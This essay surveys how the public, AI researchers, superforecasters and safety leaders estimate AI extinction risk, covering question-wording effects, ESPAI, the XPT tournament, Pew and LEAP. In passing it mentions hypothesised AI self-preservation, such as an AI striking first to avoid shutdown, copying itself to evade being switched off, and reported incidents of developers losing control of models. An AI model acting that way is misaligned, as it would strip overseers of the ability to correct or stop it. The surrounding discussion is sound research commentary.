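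This time it showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of each catastrophe as "1 in X". Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, discussed the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

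| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The widely repeated fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million is for extinction from any cause. For AI, the figure fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Because the Institute added the examples and changed the scale together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Either could have a large effect. On a percentage scale, 1% feels like a very small answer, and few people think of typing 0.0001%. A list of tiny probabilities suggests that the researchers expect a tiny answer.

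Karger's follow-up supports the second of these possibilities. When the Institute removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" and picked whichever number seemed to express it. As a similar example, Karger cites Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at around 15%.

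Neither set of medians is a reliable estimate of what people believe. Taken literally, 1 in 15 million means humanity is less likely to die out by 2100 than a random newborn is to become president. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Institute, explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked about them. Yet the choice of format has large consequences for policy, because with 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

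Examples can also correct an error. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. When Karger spoke in September 2024, he did not yet know whether examples improve forecasts on average. The Institute had not yet tried the new format on experts or superforecasters, so those groups' low percentages might shrink as well.

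### Middle options and opt-in panels

A middle option attracts people who lean slightly one way, are torn, or have hardly thought about the question. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 37% chose the middle option, whereas 89% of Quinnipiac's respondents in March took a side. The negative share was almost the same (52% in Pew's survey and 55% in Quinnipiac's), but the positive share was only 9% in Pew's, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's. Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about effects, which may explain part of this difference, but many in Pew's middle group may well be mild optimists.

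Differences in wording and sampling can reverse the balance of opinion. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% about equal amounts. Three months later, with a similar question, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good, 31% more harm, and 19% an even balance. Rethink Priorities let people choose among more degrees of good and harm, which may have drawn some of them out of the middle, but that can't explain the whole difference. If everyone who left the middle had moved to expecting more good, that group would have grown only from 9% to 36%.

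Monmouth also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which might bring hostile robots to mind. Rethink Priorities recruited its sample through Prolific, where people who like technology may be more common. Rethink Priorities adjusted its estimates for age, sex, race, income, education, party and place, but not for interest in technology.

Roser gives an extreme example of how opt-in samples can exaggerate how common rare beliefs are. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% on its randomly recruited panel. Careless answers also distort probability estimates, because they can only push a very low average upwards. If 95% of a sample sincerely answer 1% and the other 5% click at random between 0% and 100%, the mean rises to about 3.5%, while the median stays at 1%. Rethink Priorities used attention checks to remove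 some careless respondents, but the median is still safer to quote from such a sample.

### Which findings survive a change of wording

When one side has a large majority, rewording the question can change the size of that majority but usually not which side is ahead. In spring 2023, YouGov described a proposed pause on some AI research in three ways and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities used wording it considered more neutral and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities also asked very similar questions about whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was 55% in Monmouth's poll and 70% in Rethink Priorities'.

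In 2023, opinion on whether AI would do more good than harm was more evenly divided, and surveys differed on which view was more common. By 2026 opinion had become more lopsided, and in all five surveys that Roser compared, more people expected net harm than net good. All five used random samples, so their agreement shows that the result holds across different wordings, but not that an opt-in poll would find the same.

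The ranking of risks also stays fairly similar when the question changes. Nuclear war and climate change led in both British surveys. AI came below pandemics and asteroids whether people wrote their own answers or chose from a list, though with the list it was only three points behind asteroids. American respondents also put AI below asteroids in polls by YouGov and Rethink Priorities. These rankings date from 2023 and 2024, so AI may have moved up since.

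Numerical estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is asked. The same respondent may say 2% one day and 1 in 30 million on another, without having learned anything new about AI. The ratio between two answers is steadier than either answer alone. In the XPT's public sample, the median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. Comparisons between the public and experts are therefore much more informative if both groups answered the same question in the same format.

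## What do experts believe, and how far do they disagree?

Typical expert estimates of an existential catastrophe range from well under 1% to about 25%, depending on which experts answer and what exactly they estimate. Four surveys show the range:

| Group | Date | People | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the XPT | 2022 | 88 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
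| AI experts in the XPT | 2022 | 29 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at leading AI venues | 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety | 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

None of these groups is a random sample of AI experts, and none could be, because there is no agreed list of who counts as an expert.

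### The survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results had not appeared by late March 2026, when the creator of a Manifold prediction market on the survey's outcome, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline to wait for them. The detailed figures therefore come from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable systems. This suggests widespread unease, but researchers who share that policy view may estimate the risk very differently.

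As AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, the team wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 15% replied, or 2,778 people. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts then split the respondents at random between three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported these answers:

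| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version should not get a higher answer than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, for researchers as well as other people. Rounding may also exaggerate the difference, because most people answer such questions with round numbers, and a small shift in opinion can then move the median from 5% to 10%.

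Rounding also makes it hard to tell why the median has been stable. The median answer to ESPAI's question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers' views may have stayed the same, or 5% may just be a convenient way to write "unlikely, but worth taking seriously".

Many individual researchers are unsure, too. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

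### Does ESPAI exaggerate the risk?

Several researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected, among other things, that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. This complaint is fair for the question on "extremely bad" outcomes. The three versions in the table don't require this assumption, so respondents could take into account the chance that such machines never arrive.

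Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey, objecting that it asks about extinction without saying how it would happen. A vague question lets each person imagine a different disaster, so two researchers who both answer 5% may be estimating the chances of different events. But more detail would not necessarily have lowered the estimates, since the version of the question that named a cause got the highest estimates.

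Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. ESPAI therefore provides little evidence about what specialists in bias and fairness think. Other critics noted that AI Impacts has taken money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she has written up the counterarguments to the claim that AI will drive humanity extinct. The FAQ adds that money for this work is easy to raise, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder.

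The low response rate is a more serious problem, because people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' best evidence against this is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI safety enthusiasts therefore cannot have produced that figure on their own.

That check doesn't cover sceptics who refused to answer. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents didn't take part because of their opinions. If all of them put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, these sceptics would make up about 8.5% of everyone invited. The median for the whole group would then fall at roughly the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which AI Impacts says was still 5%. The assumption about the other non-respondents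 is weak, because nobody knows why most of those 15,000 or so people didn't reply.

Some of the known biases would instead lower the survey's estimates of the risk. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply gave higher estimates.

AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the survey's 5% estimate refers to extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and a researcher who expects humans to survive but lose all power over their future could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the survey shows.

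### Specialists against superforecasters

The XPT gave people much longer to think than ESPAI did. Between June and October 2022, its 169 participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the AI experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the AI experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%.

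The tournament counted an outcome as extinction only if AI reduced the world's population to below 5,000, and many of the sceptics' arguments were about how hard that would be. They argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI might strike first to prevent humans from shutting it down, and that it would only need to succeed once.

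No one can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the Institute used reciprocal scoring to encourage accuracy. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer they got. The fifth of AI experts who did best at this gave a median of 0.24% for extinction, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%. These groups contained just five AI experts and 16 superforecasters, so their estimates are weak evidence that better judges worry less. The method also rewards knowing what others think, whether or not they are right. Superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had talked to for years.

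The two groups disagree partly about how soon advanced AI will arrive, but also about how dangerous it would be. A follow-up survey provided a rough test by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. When participants instead assumed that AI causes an enormous jump in economic growth by 2070, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

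By 2025 some of the shorter-term questions had answers, and in September the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of how both groups had done. Over all subjects, they were about equally accurate. On AI, both had underestimated progress, and superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
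|---|---|---|
| Level reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Level reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Level reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results are a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of progress, though the four outcomes are closely related and shouldn't count as four separate tests. The results are much weaker evidence about extinction. Even when superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk was only 1%. Showing that they are wrong about the danger would require evidence about how advanced systems behave and how well people can control them.

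### Why safety leaders give higher numbers

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, answered a survey. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in ESPAI, and nine people answered 70% or more. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war, so these figures aren't estimates for AI alone.

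People who work in AI safety will give high estimates of the risk even if the work has never changed anyone's mind. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 200 put it at 30%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into AI safety, the field will have 8 people who say 2% and 40 who say 30%. Its median estimate will be 30%, while the median for all 1,000 researchers is 2%. The choice of whom to invite to a survey can skew the sample further. One critic of the survey estimated that the people invited represent only about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

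Safety leaders may have chosen their work because they understood the evidence sooner than others, so self-selection doesn't show that they are wrong. Self-selection also affects the researchers who build AI, since someone who believed that AI had a 30% chance of ending humanity might prefer another career. Comparing the two groups therefore can't separate what people learned in their field from what they believed when they entered it.

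The individual estimates that reach newspapers are selected even less evenly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covered a warning by Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade. It also discusses a figure of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who was assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. These three people know the technology well, but colleagues who would have said 1% had less reason to speak up, and fewer reporters would have called them.

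Petitions have a similar weakness. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Without knowing how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign, one can't work out what share of employees agree. Some signatories may also think the danger is small but want the option of slowing down.

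### Which risks come first?

Experts also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that, with business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks they considered each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed practical countermeasures, five risks remained above 10%:

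- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power

These experts look far more pessimistic than ESPAI's respondents, but their threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction. Their examples were more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone caused losses above that amount. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a loss on that scale could hold almost any view about extinction. The list also includes both unemployment and weapons, which people often treat as rival concerns.

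UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* used an open question to ask more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. It concluded that existential threats were not the main concern. ESPAI asked for probabilities, not worries, so the two results don't contradict each other. According to AI Impacts, only about 4% of the people contacted replied to the UCL survey, so it may be even less representative than ESPAI.

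People who work in national security have other priorities. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) between April and July 2026, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to US national security. Automated disinformation came second. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents said the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was at or above the level at which they would question the push for American leadership. Like the public's level of concern, this result can't be turned into a probability. The respondents answered before several incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models, and those incidents might have raised the figure.

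Of the 59 safety leaders, 43 wanted people working on existential risk to devote more resources to preventing humans from using AI to seize power. On average, the group leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to preventing a takeover by AI itself, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. The safety leaders were therefore worried about people misusing AI as well as about rogue AI.

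### Why argument hasn't settled it

Expert disagreement about AI risk doesn't seem to come only from having read different things, because a large gap remained after a long exchange of arguments. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and both groups spent weeks reading and debating. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left the concerned group's estimate more than 160 times as high.

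The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Both sides could therefore see the same evidence over several years and still disagree.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics mostly expected dangerous changes to come more slowly, which would give people time to respond.

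A central question is whether AI will speed up its own development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers about this in August and September 2025. AI could take over AI research, produce better AI and so make the research faster still. If this happens quickly, a government might have months to react to problems that it would otherwise have decades to solve. XPT participants had similarly argued that humans would find it harder to stay in control if AI improved very fast. Researchers also disagree about whether current methods can produce AI that capable. In an AAAI survey of 475 members published in 2025, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

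Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. One of those three interviewers had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of safety concepts, their objections and their reactions to arguments for concern. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about the arguments might make people more worried, but people who find the subject silly also have little reason to read about it. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration heard the arguments at length and barely changed their views.

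In the survey of 111 experts, 78% said technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so experts disagree more about the size of the danger than about whether it deserves attention.

### Whom should a layperson believe?

In a 2001 article, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with it, its credentials, its interests and biases, and its track record.

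Novices usually can't check an expert's premises. They may notice that one side answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject, but someone who argues well can still be wrong.

Counting heads is less reliable than it looks. Suppose that one expert announces that a theory is true and a follower agrees. What matters is the ratio

P(follower agrees | the theory is true) / P(follower agrees | the theory is false)

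If the follower would agree with the leader in either case, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio. The second opinion then adds no evidence, and neither would any number of others like it. Experts rarely follow each other this closely, but they do read each other's work and attend the same meetings. Some safety leaders answered the 2026 survey after reading the summit's recommended memos, so the 59 opinions provide less evidence than 59 independent ones would.

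Credentials help exclude people who know nothing about AI, but they don't show whether skill at building it, studying its safety or forecasting is most relevant. Financial interests also differ. An AI company may profit if people think its product is safe or immensely powerful, while safety organisations find it easier to raise money when people are worried.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of which experts to trust. A layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. The XPT check is the closest equivalent for AI, and it gives a modest reason to prefer the specialists' forecasts about the pace of progress. Forecasts of extinction can never be tested in a similar way, because nobody would be alive to check them if it happened.

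### Combining the estimates

A layperson who sees no good reason to prefer one group might combine their answers. The plain average of the four medians is

(0.38 + 3 + 5 + 25) / 4 ≈ 8.3%

The 25% estimate makes up three-quarters of the total, and the superforecasters' answer barely affects the average. If their answer had been a hundred times lower, at 0.0038%, the average would still be about 8.3%.

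A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to differences between small probabilities. The odds of an event are o = p / (1 − p), so 25% becomes 1 to 3, or 0.333. The four odds are about 0.0038, 0.0309, 0.0526 and 0.333. Multiplying them and taking the fourth root gives

(0.0038 × 0.0309 × 0.0526 × 0.333)^(1/4) ≈ 0.038

Converting back with p = o / (1 + o) gives 3.7%. With the superforecasters at 0.0038%, this method would give 1.2%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether someone who gives a tiny number really means it, and a single answer of exactly zero would make the result zero.

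The choice of groups affects the result at least as much as the formula does. Without the safety leaders, the geometric method gives 1.8%, and without the superforecasters it gives 7.5%. Weighting the groups equally is also a judgement, because it gives the 29 AI experts in the XPT as much weight as the 1,321 researchers in ESPAI.

The four groups also answered different questions, which is a bigger problem. The XPT asked about near-total extinction caused by AI. ESPAI added disempowerment and set no deadline, and the safety leaders estimated a combined risk from all causes. One person could answer 1% to the first question, 5% to the second and 10% to the third without contradicting themselves. Neither 8.3% nor 3.7% is the probability of any particular event, so the calculation mainly shows how much the method matters.

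People can make some decisions without agreeing on a single estimate of the risk. The XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion as if no money had yet been spent, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in their final answers. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded relative to the danger, even though they put that danger below 1%.

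## Where do the public and the experts agree, and where do they differ?

American AI experts and the American public give nearly the same answers about bias, elections and regulation. They differ most on whether AI will be good for the country. In 2024, 56% of experts expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two surveys asked identical questions, so differences in wording can't explain the gap.

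### Pew's paired surveys

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States, had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, and confirmed that their work related to AI. The conferences covered policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so this group should include more specialists in bias than ESPAI did. Nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the whole profession, so Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers, which represent only those who replied.

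| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| The effect will be negative | 15% | 35% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
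| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over AI in my own life | 57% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

"Highly concerned" combines the answers "extremely" and "very".

The two groups also largely agreed about elections and regulation. Only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to have a positive effect on elections. 56% of experts and about six in ten of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

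The public and the experts ranked four racial and ethnic groups in the same order (a rank correlation of +1) when Pew asked how well the people who design AI take account of each group's experiences and views. Among experts, 73% thought designers did so at least somewhat well for White adults, 50% for Asian adults, 27% for Black adults and 25% for Hispanic adults. The public's figures were lower, at 40%, 25%, 19% and 17%, because many more members of the public were unsure.

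The overall figures for experts hide large differences among them. Of those working at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. The public's figure was 59%, almost the same as that of the university experts.

The experts also differed by gender, with 63% of men but only 36% of women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half the experts surveyed had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. Even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

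Experience probably explains some of the gap. Nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among users, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public had found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Experts may have learned to use chatbots better, or have jobs that suit them better. They may also stand to gain more from AI financially, which could make them optimistic whether or not they are right.

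### LEAP's design and its public panel

Pew's comparison covers one point in time, whereas the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025, and it is due to continue through 2028. Participants mostly give numerical forecasts that can later be checked against events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three survey rounds, called waves. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

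The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reports 60 superforecasters and a public group of 1,400. Most of the public group were especially engaged participants from earlier research. The Institute weights their answers to match the US population, but people who enjoy long forecasting surveys may differ from others of the same age and education.

LEAP's public group is probably more favourable to AI than Americans in general. In spring 2026, 42% of the group expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public in Pew's earlier study, while the experts' figures were almost identical in the two studies. Different answer options may explain part of the gap. Public opinion is unlikely to have improved enough to explain the rest, since Pew found general concern about AI as high in 2026 as in 2024. If LEAP's group is more favourable, LEAP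 understates how far apart experts and the public are on this question.

Careless answers could also have affected the results. Murphy and colleagues checked this by comparing members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly. Neither group systematically expected faster progress, so the researchers found no sign that carelessness explains the gap between the public and experts.

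### A question about other people's answers

LEAP's best-known early result was that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. But the pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress, not how likely each scenario was.

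The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

Someone who answered about 23% could therefore think rapid progress was only 10% likely. Some participants also misunderstood the question, and at least one superforecaster has admitted answering as if it had asked for a probability. Nobody can now tell how many people interpreted it each way.

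The Institute corrected its wording. Its researchers defended the format, saying that a forecast of what the panel will say can be scored in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how rapid progress has been. They also said the error had no large effect on the main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point. A commenter raised a separate problem. Even the "slow" scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, so someone who expected less progress had no suitable option.

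### Less capable AI, worse effects

On the more reliable LEAP questions, which are about particular quantities, the public usually expects slower progress than experts do. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030 and self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips, compared with public medians of 10% and 12%.

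Expert and public views still overlap heavily. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is only 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public.

The eighth wave, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026, asked about both AI's capabilities and its effects. One question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these results:

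| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean expected impact by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Change over nine months | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median date for AI to handle eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
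| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The public therefore expects AI to be less capable than experts do, and to have worse effects. These beliefs are compatible, since a technology doesn't have to be powerful to do harm. A company might replace its support staff with a chatbot that does the job badly, leaving the workers and the customers worse off.

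Sometimes low expectations of AI make people less worried. In Pew's surveys, 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs. This is probably because 51% of experts thought AI could already drive people around better than professional drivers, compared with 19% of the public. But the public was more pessimistic than experts about the jobs of musicians, teachers and doctors.

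The public also considers a serious accident or attack less likely. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts seem to expect both larger benefits and more disasters from AI than the public does, but the public is more doubtful that the benefits will outweigh the harms.

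Experts and the public don't always worry equally about the harms they both expect. In LEAP, about two-thirds of experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships. In Pew's earlier surveys, 57% of the public but only 37% of experts were highly concerned about losing human connection. The surveys differ in year and sample, but experts may think this harm is real and still consider it less important than other things.

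### Which group has been nearest so far?

Some of LEAP's forecasts are already out of date. The evaluation organisation METR measures the longest software task an AI model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave began. The median forecasts for the record by the end of 2026 were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public.

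On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast. If the final figure is above 3.45 hours, the superforecasters will be the closest. This is very likely because developers have released stronger models since. But their forecast was only a tenth of an hour higher than the experts', which is too small a difference to show greater skill.

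The forecasts for eight-hour tasks differ much more. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes

log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.37 doublings

If AI reached eight hours only at the end of the year each group predicted, the record would take about 1.9 years to double on the superforecasters' date, 3.4 years on the experts' and 8.5 years on the public's. The record had just doubled in a single update, so all three dates look too late, the public's by far the most.

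LEAP had earlier asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between August and September 2025. According to Aigazine, experts put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

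The experts disagreed widely: a quarter put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Aigazine gives no public estimate, so this question can't show which group was nearest. The public probably gave a lower chance, since it expected less progress on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The public's median forecast was that AI would solve 50% of the problems by 2030, while the experts' was 75%.

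LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which scores people and AI systems on the same forecasting questions. The median forecasts were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses these results. In July 2026 the Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters.

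In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes what that means. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters it had tested had clearly beaten that price. An AI system could therefore score well by staying close to the price it was given. If AI clearly overtakes the superforecasters before 2029, their date will be the nearest of the three, whether or not Dominus is right.

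On these questions, the groups that expected faster progress have generally been closer to the truth. Superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but they now expect some milestones sooner. None of this shows that experts or superforecasters are also better at judging whether AI's effects will be good.

### Economists and the public on growth and work

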